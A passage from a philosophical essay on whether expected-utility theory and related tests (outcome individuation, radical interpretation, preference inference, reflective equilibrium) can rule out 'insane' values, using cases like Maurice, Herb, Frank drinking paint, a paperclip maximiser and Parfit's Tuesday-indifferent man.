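Maurice prefers "home instead of Rome" to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Transitivity therefore requires him to prefer "home instead of Rome" to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because if the alternative is mountaineering, he would be staying home instead of mountaineering, not instead of going to Rome. But Dreier thinks Maurice can imagine the choice by asking himself whether he would stay home if there were nothing cowardly about turning down the mountains. His preferences are consistent if he would stay home, and inconsistent if he would still go mountaineering. Dreier would also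 call him irrational if he hadn't noticed that his preferences run in a circle, or if he had noticed but didn't care which alternative he was turning down.

A Humean can accept this test, because it compares Maurice's preferences only with one another. The test also helps with Bea, since continuity still requires her to accept some gamble between death and having two dollars *without* having risked her life. No such gamble could exist, but we could ask her to imagine one.

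The drawback is that the test restricts only what people would say about impossible choices, so someone can pass it by giving suitable answers, whatever he does. Broome had already allowed for this, concluding that even a moderate Humean must let people have any pattern of *practical* preferences, which are preferences between options they could actually choose between. Dreier answers that the test still has practical significance, because whether an action is rational depends on the preferences behind it, and whether those are rational depends on the person's other preferences.

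Filipović accepts that people can have preferences about impossible choices. Savage's theory already relies on such preferences when it includes acts that produce the same outcome in every state of the world. He objects that Herb could pass the test too. Herb likes Fiat when the alternative is Renault, so he may well say that he prefers "Fiat instead of Renault" to Volkswagen. Once he says so, he counts as rational, though his way of choosing shares is as silly as before.

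Mamou, writing in the philosophy journal *Topoi*, gives two counterexamples to Dreier. In one, Mauricette makes the same choices as Maurice for different reasons. She prefers mountaineering to staying at home because she loves skiing, and Rome to mountaineering because she loves the city. But she prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because she is very aware of the rivalry between Italy and her own country, and she gets homesick in Italy when she could have stayed at home. Her preferences make as much sense as Maurice's. The test is whether she prefers staying at home, having turned down Rome, to mountaineering. She seems not to, because she would rather ski, so someone can fail the test without being irrational.

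The second counterexample, Alanis, is like Mauricette except that she is so relieved to avoid being homesick in Rome that she prefers staying home, when the alternative is Rome, even to skiing. She passes the test, but Mamou argues that this doesn't justify her circle of choices, because the circle comes from her feelings about Rome and the test is about home.

Dreier has a good answer to the first example. Mauricette distinguishes two ways of being in Rome, so we should divide Rome and leave home as it is. Her preferences are then

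Rome instead of mountaineering ≻ mountaineering ≻ home ≻ Rome instead of home.

Transitivity now requires her to prefer "Rome instead of mountaineering" to home, and she presumably does, since she loves the city and wouldn't be homesick. A test of consistency doesn't have to explain why Alanis makes her choices.

But to give this answer, we have to know which outcome to divide, and we learned that from Mauricette's reasons. If we didn't know her reasons, we might have to divide all three options. That gives six outcomes and fifteen pairs. She could face only three of those pairs in practice. Mamou doubts that people should have to consider so many impossible choices before anyone accepts that they are rational.

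### What the person cares about

Philip Pettit thinks we should look at reasons from the start. In his view, an option's properties motivate us. If a man wants to see a film but his mother wants to spend the evening with him, going to the cinema attracts him because he would see the film and puts him off because it would disappoint her. Pettit's rule, as Thoma describes it, is to treat two outcomes as distinct if and only if they differ in a quality the agent cares about. We can't define caring about a quality in terms of preferences over outcomes, because we would then need a list of outcomes before we could apply the rule.

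Maurice cares about not being a coward, so he may count staying home as two different outcomes, depending on which alternative he turned down. Herb cares only about returns, and the return on a Fiat share doesn't depend on which other share he turned down. So choosing the Fiat share is a single outcome for him, and his preferences are circular. The rule gives the verdicts most people would expect, and we don't have to decide whether cowardice is bad or returns are worth having.

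The moderate Humean's best reply to Broome seems to be that it is irrational to prefer one outcome to another *if you don't care about anything that distinguishes them*. Broome assumes that if a preference between two outcomes is irrational, it is because of their content. Under the Humean's rule, such a preference is irrational because it doesn't fit the person's other attitudes. No preference is irrational on its own under this rule, because the person could always have cared about the difference.

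The reply has drawbacks. Pettit infers that decision theory can't stand alone and has to borrow an account of what people care about from everyday psychology. An observer who knows only what someone chooses can't check whether their preferences are consistent. The rule is also very permissive. If Herb did care, for its own sake, about never holding Fiat when he could have had Volkswagen, his preferences would be consistent, and he could even lose money contentedly. Transitivity would rule out circular preferences only for people who care about nothing that would remove the circle. Someone who chooses carelessly can still violate this weak requirement.

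### Taking the description as given

Mamou replies to Broome that the theory was never meant to choose the description. If a textbook describes a bet on the colour of a ball by listing only the sums of money, it assumes that the bettor doesn't care about the colours themselves. Using any description in decision theory means assuming that it includes everything relevant to the agent. Maurice may offer the list with one home on it or the list with two, but he can't claim that both are complete. He is irrational if the shorter list is complete, but not if the longer one is.

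According to Mamou, moderate Humeanism is a claim about preferences over outcomes once we have described them. It neither permits nor forbids dividing an outcome in two, so Mamou thinks Broome is wrong to say that a moderate Humean must reject every limit on doing so. Mamou proposes a separate theory of how to represent a decision, which we would apply before checking the axioms, but concedes that this theory might itself restrict what people can rationally prefer.

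Filipović objects that the assumption by itself excludes almost nobody. Herb knows how he feels about each pairing, so a complete list of what is relevant to him would include Fiat twice. If the separate theory doesn't allow both entries, then that theory alone excludes him.

Mamou is right that people shouldn't be able to switch lists whenever someone finds a cycle in their preferences. But even if we forbid this, we still have to decide whether a person can be wrong to put something on his list. That is close to the original question of whether he can be wrong to care about it, and assigning that question to another theory doesn't answer it.

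### Whose description does the dealer use?

Whether a person loses money to a money pump doesn't settle which outcomes are really different. Suppose Maurice has a ticket for a mountaineering trip. A dealer charges him a small sum to exchange it for a trip to Rome, and another to give up Rome and stay at home. Then the dealer offers him the mountaineering trip again. Staying at home would now be cowardly, so Maurice pays a third time and ends up with the ticket he started with. He has lost money, yet his preferences are transitive if staying at home instead of going to Rome and staying at home instead of going mountaineering count as different outcomes.

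Broome thinks this is unfair to Maurice. Until the last offer, Maurice was enjoying a day at home with nothing cowardly about it, and the offer itself took that away. In Broome's words, it is "as though you stole his shirt and then sold it back to him". Filipović replies that the dealer has no secret knowledge and plays no trick, but only makes offers that Maurice accepts. If money pumps are supposed to show why consistency is useful, consistency ought to protect people against such a dealer.

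Both points seem right. Maurice's loss doesn't show that his preferences conflict, because on his own list of outcomes he never had the same one twice. But Herb can say the same about his shares. The dealer trades tickets and shares, while the axioms apply to outcomes, so we can't tell whether a money pump has exposed an inconsistency until we know which outcomes are the same.

Filipović proposes using the dealer's list, where outcomes are things that people can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are. Staying at home is then one outcome, however Maurice came to do it. The list can still include some history, such as whether $100 was stolen or received as a gift, because that difference doesn't depend on what else is available. On this list, Maurice and the dinner guest do have circular preferences. Filipović accepts this and concludes that circular preferences are sometimes rational,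 so transitivity is not a universal requirement. He suggests that in some situations a person does well to take the first acceptable option, and someone who does this will never cycle through the options.

This keeps the list short and simple, but circular preferences no longer show that anything is wrong. We would first have to decide whether transitivity applies to the person's situation. To excuse Maurice but still fault Herb, we would have to look at their reasons, which takes the same kind of judgement as before.

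### How much judgement the theory needs

If none of these replies works and Broome is right, expected-utility theory needs some judgements about which differences between outcomes matter, and strict Humeans are wrong to say that no preference is irrational on its own. But the theory may still be unable to detect insane values, because the judgements it needs may be very modest.

Transitivity would forbid some preferences if we required people to be indifferent between outcomes that differ *only* in which alternative they turned down. Maurice and the dinner guest satisfy this rule because their outcomes also differ in cowardice and politeness, respectively. Herb, as first described, violates it. Filipović shows that the rule is easy to get around by describing another version of Herb. This Herb thinks Italian car shares will do worse than German ones because Italy was subordinate to Germany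 in the Second World War, but he thinks of this only when he compares Fiat with Volkswagen. Even this weak rule restricts the content of preferences, so a strict Humean has to reject it. Someone who accepted only this rule could still agree with Hume that a man makes no error of reason if he would sooner see the world end than have his finger scratched.

A paperclip maximiser satisfies the rule. It is indifferent between any two outcomes with the same number of paperclips, so it never cares which alternative it turned down. A requirement of indifference can only rule out caring about differences that don't matter, but much of what seems wrong with the maximiser is that it ignores differences that do matter. For example, it is indifferent between building a factory on waste ground and building one where a town now stands, if both would make the same number of paperclips. No requirement of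 indifference would make it prefer the waste ground in that choice.

Broome's principle is unlikely to show that Hume's man is inconsistent either. He may list the destruction of the world and a scratched finger as separate outcomes, because they obviously differ in ways that make it rational to prefer one to the other. The principle requires only that some preference between them be rational, and doesn't specify which outcome he should prefer.

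We could add stronger requirements. One more paperclip that nobody will ever use arguably makes nothing better, so perhaps an agent ought to be indifferent between a million useless paperclips and a million and one. This requirement would rule out the machine's central preference, and Broome could consistently accept it because he ties justifiers to goodness. He also suggests in *Ethics out of Economics* that we can replace "prefers" with "is better than" throughout the theory and use the axioms to study the structure of goodness. But "is worse than" satisfies the axioms equally well, so we can't use them to find out which of two outcomes is better.

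The emptiness problem doesn't give us a reason to adopt the stronger requirement. The weak rule about rejected alternatives is enough for transitivity to rule out some preferences, whether or not useless paperclips are worth making. Condemning the machine requires a separate argument that such paperclips aren't worth making.

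## What must be assumed before an agent can be given a utility function

We know what Herb and Maurice prefer because philosophers invented them and stipulated their preferences. We have to infer real people's preferences from what they do and say. This matters for insane values because the axioms permit a man to prefer the end of the world to a scratched finger, but perhaps nobody who applied the theory properly would ever conclude that he does.

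### Drinking from a can of paint

Suppose Frank picks up an open can of paint and drinks from it. He may want to drink paint, or he may want water and think the can contains some. Let leaving the can alone have a utility of 0, and let w and q be his utilities for drinking water and drinking paint. If p is his probability that the can contains water, and he maximises expected utility, all we can infer is that

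p × w + (1 − p) × q ≥ 0.

If w is 10 and q is −50, this holds as long as he is at least 5/6 confident that the can contains water. If w is −1 and q is 10, so that he likes paint and mildly dislikes water, it holds unless he is more than 10/11 confident that the can contains water. We cannot determine w, q and his confidence from one observation.

Further observations may not tell us whether Frank wants water or paint. If we put a glass of water next to the can and he takes the glass, perhaps he wanted water all along and can now see where it is. Or perhaps he wants paint and thinks the glass contains it. Whatever he reaches for, we can swap water and paint in both his beliefs and his desires and still predict the same movement.

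Savage's theorem derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences, but these must be preferences between acts whose outcomes we have already described. Frank's taking the glass reveals a preference for water only if he thinks there is water in it. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, point out that even a preference for tea over coffee is a mental state with content, so an interpreter who starts from bodily movements can't take it for granted.

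### Charity and the saucer of mud

*Radical interpretation* is the philosopher Donald Davidson's name for working out what a person believes and desires from what he does. In *Radical interpretation*, Lewis (1974) imagines an interpreter who knows every physical fact about a man but nothing about his mind. Lewis uses this case to ask what makes it true that the man wants one thing and not another.

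Lewis proposes six principles, four of which concern the man's language. The other two are the Rationalization Principle and the Principle of Charity. Under the first, the interpreter should attribute beliefs and desires that make his behaviour the option with the highest expected utility. Both readings of Frank satisfy this. To choose between them, the interpreter needs the Principle of Charity, under which she should represent him as "believing what he ought to believe, and desiring what he ought to desire". Davidson similarly looked for a theory on which a person is consistent, "a believer of truths, and a lover of the good".

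In its crudest form, charity means attributing our own beliefs and desires to everyone. Lewis prefers a version that allows for mistakes we would have made in the other person's place. If Frank's workmates keep their drinking water in old paint cans, we should expect him to think this can holds water too. For desires, Lewis suggests that a single set of basic values should produce roughly our desires given our beliefs, and roughly Frank's given his. We and Frank both want to quench our thirst, but only Frank thinks the can will help. Lewis requires only an approximate match because training can also change people's basic values, for example by teaching them to like raw eel.

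Elizabeth Anscombe makes a related demand in *Intention* (1957). If a man says he wants a saucer of mud, we can ask him what is desirable about it. If he says that nothing is, and that he simply wants it, she thinks we no longer understand what he means by "want". He could easily meet the demand by saying that the mud feels cool on his hands, or that it comes from the river where he grew up. His answer doesn't have to be admirable. Anscombe thinks we can understand even Milton's Satan, who makes evil his good, if he values the freedom of a will that submits to nobody.

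These ideas suggest that we screen out insane values when we apply expected-utility theory, even though its axioms don't rule them out. An interpreter always has several utility functions to choose from, and should choose one that makes sense of the agent. If the one she chooses ranks drinking paint above everything else, she has a reason to look for another interpretation, on which Frank is mistaken, or joking, or wants something we can understand.

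### When charity gives way

This is good advice the first time we see Frank drink. Suppose one person in a thousand would mistake the can for water, and one in a million wants to drink paint. A mistake is then a thousand times more likely. Now suppose Frank reads the label aloud and opens a second can. If nine in ten people who want to drink paint would do this, but only one in 100,000 of those who had made the mistake, the new evidence favours paint by 90,000 to 1. It is now 90 times more likely that he wants paint than that he made a mistake. Some people crave earth and eat it, a condition doctors call pica. A doctor who always found another explanation would never diagnose it.

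This calculation treats charity as a rule for guessing, whereas Lewis treats it as part of what it is to have beliefs and desires. His interpreter already knows all the physical facts, so she has no more evidence to gather. But she may not be able to make all of Frank's attitudes sensible. If he would keep drinking the paint whatever was on its label and however it tasted, she can give him ordinary desires only by giving him mad beliefs, such as that the printers are conspiring to deceive him and he can't trust his own sense of taste. Charity applies to beliefs too, so at some point it becomes more charitable to say that he likes paint.

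Lewis also requires only that a person's beliefs and desires fit the principles "more or less". Hume's man can want his breakfast, look both ways before he crosses the road and love his children, and still have one appalling preference. A creature with only bizarre ends might fit the principles so badly that, on Lewis's definition, it had no desires at all. We could say this about the paperclip maximiser, but it would be just as destructive if we didn't call its goal a desire.

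In *Postscripts to “Radical Interpretation”*, Lewis (1983) conceded that he had stated the problem "in an unduly individualistic way". If the interpreter can also consider other people, she may have another way to recognise an odd desire. For instance, she might find that the same kind of brain state makes Frank reach for paint and everyone else reach for the drinks they like.

We don't need charity to interpret an agent if we know how it works. A programmer who has written a machine to choose whichever action it expects to produce the most paperclips doesn't have to wonder whether it is after something more sensible, and charity would only mislead her into thinking it was.

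So charity doesn't show that insane values are impossible or even rare. If it usually gives the right answer about people, that is because most people want fairly ordinary things, which we can only know from other evidence. Charity does suggest that insane values are hard to recognise, because a careful interpreter will want a lot of evidence before attributing them, and a careless one may explain away real ones.

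The interpreter also supplies the standard of what makes sense. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson note that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would charitably interpret the same woman in three different ways. Lewis anticipates the complaint that we are relying on our own opinion of what people ought to want, and asks whether we should instead go by an opinion we don't hold. That is a fair reply, but it means the screening depends on the interpreter's values. Interpreters who longed for the end of the world could use the same axioms and the same principle of charity, and would find Hume's man easy to understand.

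### Does everything maximise something?

If we put no limits on what an agent might want, we can too easily attribute a utility function to it. Carlsmith asks whether a rock is maximising a function that favours just sitting there, and whether a twitching madman might be maximising one that assigns 1 to twitching exactly as he does and 0 to everything else. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson mention a less obvious case from the philosopher Robert Williams. On a "bubble" interpretation, a person thinks it very unlikely that anything happens outside her immediate surroundings, and doesn't care what happens there. If she posts a cheque for famine relief, perhaps all she wants is to feel the envelope leave her hand.

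If every object maximises something, then saying that an agent maximises expected utility tells us nothing about it. Carlsmith replies that this worry conflates two questions. The first is whether every set of preferences has a utility function. Not every set does, because circular preferences don't. The second is whether a physical system has preferences and, if so, which ones. Carlsmith thinks this question is hard and doesn't try to answer it in general. He argues that the rock and the madman seem to make the theory trivial only because we don't know how to answer the second question, and so accept any preferences that fit the behaviour.

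Carlsmith suggests a test in which God takes the madman outside the world and offers him two buttons. Button A would create a world in which he twitches in exactly this way, and button B one in which he is sane and healthy. Carlsmith thinks the madman wouldn't consistently press A, but would twitch until he hit one of the buttons at random. The twitching is therefore something that happens to him rather than a goal of his.

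The test requires us to assume that the madman understands the offer, but not that he wants what he ought to want. If he pressed A every time, wherever God put the buttons, we would have good evidence that he valued the twitching. So we can distinguish a man with a bizarre goal from a man with no goal.

Carlsmith also thinks people do little to defend their choices by citing a utility function that fits them. Someone who saves one life for certain, instead of taking a 1 per cent chance of saving a thousand, can say that he values one life more than a thousand. Someone who has lost money to a money pump by trading fruit can say that he just likes it when fruit changes hands. But if these claims are false, both people have still chosen badly by their own standards.

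### A summary or a state of mind

Whether a utility function can misdescribe someone depends on what utility is. Thoma distinguishes *constructivists*, who treat utility as only a summary of preferences, from *realists*, who treat it as something psychological, such as strength of desire. If a person's preferences satisfy the axioms, a constructivist who knows all of them has nothing more to learn about her utilities, but a realist may still have much to learn, such as how strongly she desires each outcome.

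Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that being representable as an expected-utility maximiser is not the same as being one. We can represent a cash machine as a tireless human bank teller, but it isn't one. They also imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximises expected utility, acquires the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but keeps all his old preferences. The representation theorem still assigns him his old probabilities and utilities, because it depends only on his preferences. But he no longer maximises expected utility, because his preferences fit his old beliefs and desires rather than his new ones. For a realist, then, a person could have monstrous desires even if all his preferences were respectable.

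We can also make the opposite mistake and attribute a strange value to someone who has only failed to do what he wanted. Jones wants nothing more than to drink the glass of old whisky in front of him, but he pours it down the sink. We could represent his behaviour as that of a puritan who maximises expected utility.

Thoma lists three assumptions needed to infer a person's desires from her choices. Her choices must usually reflect her preferences, her preferences must usually satisfy the axioms, and the utilities from the representation theorem must match her actual desires. All three can fail. Meacham and Weisberg note that many people will drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill but not on a $2,295 computer. We could say they get special satisfaction from a bargain on groceries, but if we count every impulse and bias as part of utility, it becomes merely "the residue of preference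 once belief is factored out", and the claim that people ought to maximise it becomes trivial.

A constructivist can answer that the requirement is to have preferences that satisfy the axioms, which people often fail to do. This keeps the theory from being trivial, but it leaves only the original consistency check, which Hume's man can pass. Lewis answers instead that having a desire just *is* being correctly interpreted as having it, so an interpreter who finds the correct interpretation can't be wrong about the desire. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that the existing theorems can't support this view, because any method based on them will leave the correct interpretation undetermined, fail to apply to ordinary people, or require information that the interpreter can't get.

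### Goals and mistakes

Jones might be a whisky-lover who made a mistake or a puritan who didn't. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this kind of ambiguity is completely general. They work on machines that learn what people want by watching them. In their model, a person has a *reward function* R, which gives a number to each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns R into behaviour. The planner contains all her biases and mistakes. The machine knows her *policy* π, which specifies what she would do in every situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function such that

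p(R) = π.

The theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, some planner produces π from R. The proof is short because a planner can ignore R and always produce π. But a planner can also take the person's goals into account. Hume's man prefers the destruction of the world to a scratch on his finger. If he always chose what he wanted least, he would accept the scratch to save the world, as an ordinary woman would.

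| Person | World survives | World ends | Planner | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary woman | 1 | 0 | Take the higher number | World survives |
| Hume's man, hopelessly bad at getting what he wants | 0 | 1 | Take the lower number | World survives |

An agent who always chooses what she values most behaves identically in every situation to one who has the opposite values and always chooses what she values least. Observing an agent in enough different situations would determine her reward function, apart from harmless changes of scale, if she never made mistakes, but not if her mistakes were unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann add that if a machine acts on its best guess about a person's goals, the loss could be at least half as large as the worst possible one.

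Choosing the simpler explanation does not rule out the incompetent destroyer. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few more symbols, so the incompetent destroyer is about as simple as the ordinary woman. Other absurd explanations are simpler still. She might have no goals, only a fixed set of habits. She might be perfectly rational and want only to do exactly what she does, like the twitching madman as first described. Or she might hate everything she does and always choose what she hates most. Each of these explanations needs little more than a program for her policy, and no explanation of her behaviour can be much shorter than that.

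A realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify details such as how much an irrelevant number affects what she will pay for a box of chocolates, and why it has less effect on what she will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim informally and call it a conjecture. Their results about simplicity also assume a reasonable programming language, because for any explanation we could invent a language that makes it very short.

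In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and decides to call. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to seduce him by letting him win and have judged from his confident manner that she will probably lose. These opposite goals lead to the same call. Looking inside the agent may help us tell them apart. If we saw that Alice's decision procedure estimates her chances of winning from the cards and calls when they are above one half, we would conclude that she wants the money. But we would have to know that the part labelled as an estimate from the cards really is one. A programmer may know this about her own machine, but nobody knows it about the corresponding parts of a human brain.

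People guess one another's motives all the time, and their guesses often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share *normative assumptions* about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that they can't have learned these from observation alone. Charity is one such assumption. Mazeika and colleagues relied on another when they interpreted GPT-4o's habit of answering "A" as indifference rather than a mistake.

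The assumptions can be weaker than Lewis's. Armstrong and Mindermann see promise in first assuming that a person is roughly rational and then adjusting to fit her systematic errors. This counts against the incompetent destroyer, because someone who always chooses what he wants least is not even roughly rational. Excluding the woman who wants only to do exactly what she does takes a further assumption, such as that people usually care about the results of their movements and not the movements themselves. Neither assumption requires anyone's goals to be good, so an interpreter who made both could still conclude that a machine wants paperclips, or that a man wants to drink paint if he reads the label and opens a second can.

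## Testing values by reflective equilibrium

Suppose an interpreter correctly works out that Frank wants to drink paint. Frank can still ask himself whether paint is worth drinking. He can't use expected-utility theory to answer this, because its axioms apply to his preferences, not to what he thinks of them. In the reflective-equilibrium check, he looks for an answer he can accept along with everything else he believes.

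### The procedure

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described the method in the 1950s to explain how we justify rules of inference. In his view, we give up a rule if it leads to an inference we refuse to accept, and we give up an inference if it breaks a rule we refuse to change. John Rawls applied the method to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and named it reflective equilibrium.

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) describes a person who starts with her existing commitments on a subject, proposes principles to account for them, and changes one or the other wherever they conflict.

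Rawls admitted only *considered judgements*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium*, a person makes these when she is reasonably well informed, isn't frightened or upset, and has nothing to gain or lose from the answer. Rawls also left out judgements she has little confidence in. Knight, in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, objects to leaving these out. Suppose someone is inclined, without much confidence, to accept what one principle implies about ten cases, but she is certain that a rival principle is right about one of them. If only confident judgements count, she must choose the rival. Knight thinks she should weigh the ten hesitant judgements against the certain one.

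A rule that excludes judgements people make while upset may also be a mistake. Someone could argue that anger helps us recognise injustice, so the rule takes sides on a moral question. Beisbart and Brun would leave such decisions to background theories, for example a theory of when anger distorts judgement, and apply those theories during the process of reflective equilibrium.

None of Rawls's conditions excludes a judgement because of its content. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, someone could start with the judgement that killing at random is morally required.

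Ideally, a person would consider every plausible principle and every relevant argument, but Rawls doubted that anyone could. In practice, she compares a few of them and stops when she sees no reason for further changes. Even her firmest convictions are "provisional fixed points", which she may revise in response to a later argument.

### Narrow and wide equilibrium

In a *narrow* reflective equilibrium, a person finds principles that fit the judgements she already has and makes only small corrections. In a *wide* one, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and what she knows about psychology, economics and other subjects. Rawls and most of his followers prefer the wide version because the narrow one can do little more than make a person's prejudices more consistent.

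Defenders of reflective equilibrium disagree about how much a person may change her judgements. The philosopher Michael DePaul describes a conservative version in which she revises them only to remove conflicts, and always keeps the ones she held more firmly at the start. He remarks that once she has supplied her starting judgements and how firmly she holds them, a machine could perhaps do the rest. In the radical version, which he and Knight prefer, she may reject even her firmest starting judgements if reflection persuades her to. Knight would also have her seek out experiences that make up for gaps in her own. For example, a middle-class white man might watch a film about the lives of working-class black women.

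### Judgements about what is worth wanting

A smoker may prefer having a cigarette to going without, and also think that smoking isn't worth what it does to him. The consistency check uses his preference, while reflective equilibrium uses his opinion that smoking isn't worth it. He can support that opinion with reasons, and it may conflict with his other opinions. If he only feels an urge to smoke and has no opinion about its worth, he has nothing to adjust.

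If a paperclip maximiser has preferences but no opinions about whether they are worth having, it can't begin to test them by reflective equilibrium, so it doesn't fail the test.

A Humean can use reflective equilibrium even if, as Hume might say, an opinion about what is worth wanting is only another passion. Smith (2024), in *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, argues that even people who think value judgements express desires must explain why we try to make those judgements more general, coherent and unified. If the judgements are desires, then we try to revise some of our desires in this way.

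Smith also thinks that coherence requires a person's desires to follow his judgements about what is desirable. So if the smoker concludes after reflection that he has no good reason to smoke but still wants to, he is not coherent until he loses that desire.

### Revenge at any cost

Nadia's business partner Martin cheated her out of £50,000, and she wants to ruin him whatever it costs. Taken literally, this gives his ruin the same priority over everything else that Bea gives to staying alive, so it violates continuity. Nadia can satisfy the axioms by valuing his ruin at a very large but finite amount. The consistency check then has no further objection, but she may have one herself when she compares the aim with her other judgements:

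- It is worth any cost to ruin Martin.
- It would be wrong to harm his children, who did nothing.
- A punishment should be in proportion to the offence.
- Her sister was foolish to spend six years and most of her savings suing a neighbour over a fence.

Nadia formed her opinion about Martin on the night she found out, so Rawls would set it aside until she had calmed down. She still holds it a month later, so it counts as one of her considered judgments. Rawls also requires that she have nothing to gain or lose, which is harder for her to meet because anyone deciding what to want from her own life has a stake in the answer.

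She begins with the principle that punishing someone who has seriously wronged you is worth any sacrifice. But if she ruins Martin, his children will lose their home. She can stop caring about the children or change the principle. She is more confident that the children matter than that the principle is right, so she limits it to sacrifices that she alone would bear.

Next, she imagines that Martin goes bankrupt through bad luck and never connects it with what he did to her. To her surprise, this doesn't satisfy her. She would rather he kept his house and publicly admitted that he had cheated her. She gives up the judgement that his ruin is worth any sacrifice, and decides that making people answer for what they have done is worth a lot, but not everything.

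Nadia then applies this principle to her sister, who would have dropped the lawsuit at any time for an apology. The principle implies that her sister's aim was reasonable and that her only mistake was giving up too much for it. Nadia finds this convincing, and this time she changes her judgement to fit the principle.

To reach a wide equilibrium, she also has to consider the view that punishment is justified only when it prevents further harm, and any evidence on whether revenge makes people feel better. Her belief that Martin acted freely may support her principle, but not if her only reason for believing it is that he deserves to suffer. Under what the philosopher Norman Daniels calls the *independence constraint*, a background theory adds support only if it rests on something other than the judgements it is supposed to support.

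Nadia might have reached a different equilibrium. If she had been surer about Martin than about his children, she might have decided that families share a wrongdoer's guilt, remained unconvinced by the arguments against collective punishment, and still thought ruining Martin was worth any cost. Rawls accepted that a person might reach different equilibria depending on where she started and how she reflected. The order of her examples may also matter. A 2015 study by Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found that the order and wording of cases influenced even professional philosophers, and that reflection and expertise didn't reduce the effect.

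### Brandt's facts and Harsanyi's exclusions

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that reflective equilibrium gave too much authority to the opinions people start with. He argued that a person's confidence in a moral judgement is no evidence that the judgement deserves it. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he proposed testing desires by a process he called *cognitive psychotherapy*. The person repeatedly and vividly imagines the relevant facts, without praise, blame or reward to influence her, and any desire that survives counts as rational.

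The test works well for a man who can't stand dogs because one bit him when he was four. His aversion fades as he thinks about how few dogs bite. It works badly for a sadist, who may want to cause his victim's pain more as he imagines it more vividly. Hume's man might picture everyone on Earth dying, repeat this every morning for a year, and still prefer it to a scratch. Brandt would then have to call his preference rational.

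Brandt wanted the test to involve no value judgements, so he counted a fact as relevant if thinking about it would affect the desire. The philosopher Allan Gibbard objected that a person might lose all wish to eat in company if he vividly imagined the other diners' digestion. It would be odd to conclude that his enjoyment of dinner parties had been irrational. The natural reply, that facts about digestion have no bearing on whether a dinner party is worth going to, is a value judgement about the content of the desire.

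Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, finds the same difficulty in what he calls the Deliberative Theory, on which people have most reason to do what would best achieve what they would want if they knew the facts, were thinking clearly and were free from distorting influences. A defender might say that nobody thinking clearly would prefer the destruction of the world to a scratch. Parfit replies that if this is true by definition, the defender has already decided which desires are irrational, and if it is a prediction about people, it may be false. Even if the prediction is true, he adds, a complete theory of rationality should count such desires as irrational rather than rely on nobody having them.

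The economist John Harsanyi argued that a utilitarian adding up everyone's welfare should replace people's actual preferences with the ones they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest possible care and were in the state of mind best suited to rational choice. A patient who wants a useless medicine because he thinks it will cure him would not want it if he knew the facts. Harsanyi then excluded antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism, envy, resentment and malice.

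This second step is explicitly a judgement about content. It removes Nadia's original wish to ruin Martin, however well informed she is. But Harsanyi doesn't claim that sadists are irrational, only that their malice shouldn't count towards the total. The preference of Hume's man might not be excluded, because he needn't wish anybody ill. He just cares more about his finger, and Harsanyi would have to rely on everyone else's preferences to outweigh his.

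### Agony on a Tuesday

Parfit's best-known example of an irrational desire is that of a man who cares about pain and pleasure in every part of his future except Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain next Wednesday, even though he minds pain as much as anyone once Tuesday comes. He knows that the agony will be worse, that he will be the one who feels it, and that "Tuesday" is only an arbitrary name on a calendar.

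Suppose that on Monday he has a mildly painful operation booked for Wednesday. The clinic offers to do it on Tuesday without an anaesthetic for an extra £5, and he pays. On Tuesday morning he pays another £5 to move it back to Wednesday, so he has spent £10 and has the same booking he started with.

If the operation causes ten units of pain on Tuesday or one on Wednesday, the man's utilities on Monday are 0 for Tuesday and −1 for Wednesday. By Tuesday morning they are −10 and −1. He can satisfy all four axioms on each day, so we have to compare the two days to find a conflict. We can do this using Hammond's requirement that the number of stages in a choice shouldn't affect where an agent ends up. The man violates it because he would have the operation on Tuesday if his choice on Monday were binding, but on Wednesday if he could change the booking.

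He needn't lose any money, because he can keep his £5 if he realises on Monday that he would only change the booking back. But he still fails Hammond's requirement, as Ulysses did when he had to choose in two stages.

The requirement doesn't determine how he should change. He could start caring about Tuesdays in advance, which would save him a lot of pain. Or he could stop caring about them when they arrive, and then he would always have the operation on Tuesday and never try to undo it.

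A check over time can also miss extreme neglect of one's own future. Parfit describes a man who cares equally about everything in the next twelve months and half as much about anything later. He prefers three weeks of pain in thirteen months to two weeks in eleven months, because he counts the three weeks as one and a half. Two months later, both periods are less than a year away and he would rather have the two weeks, so the check catches him. But someone else might halve the weight of a pain for every month of delay. He would accept a pain a thousand times worse in order to have it ten months later, because halving ten times divides its weight by 1,024. As time passes, the weights of both pains grow in the same proportion, so he never changes his mind while he still has a choice, and the check misses him.

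### Street's defence and Chappell's reply

The philosopher Sharon Street thinks that people's reasons depend on the values they happen to start with, and she defended the man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. The philosopher Richard Chappell explains and criticises her argument in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009).

Street considers two ways to understand the case. In one, which matches Parfit's description, the man's preferences change at midnight. His earlier self plots to make his Tuesday self suffer, and his Tuesday self tries to undo the plot, almost as if another agent took over his body once a week. We may then be objecting to what he does to this other agent against its will, which is a moral complaint rather than a charge of irrationality.

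On the other reading, his indifference to pain lasts through Tuesday itself. Street calls this man Indy and imagines that he evolved to have a regular psychological cycle. On Tuesdays he is as detached from pain as a Buddhist monk who calmly endures hot coals. She argues that he no longer seems obviously irrational when we picture this in detail.

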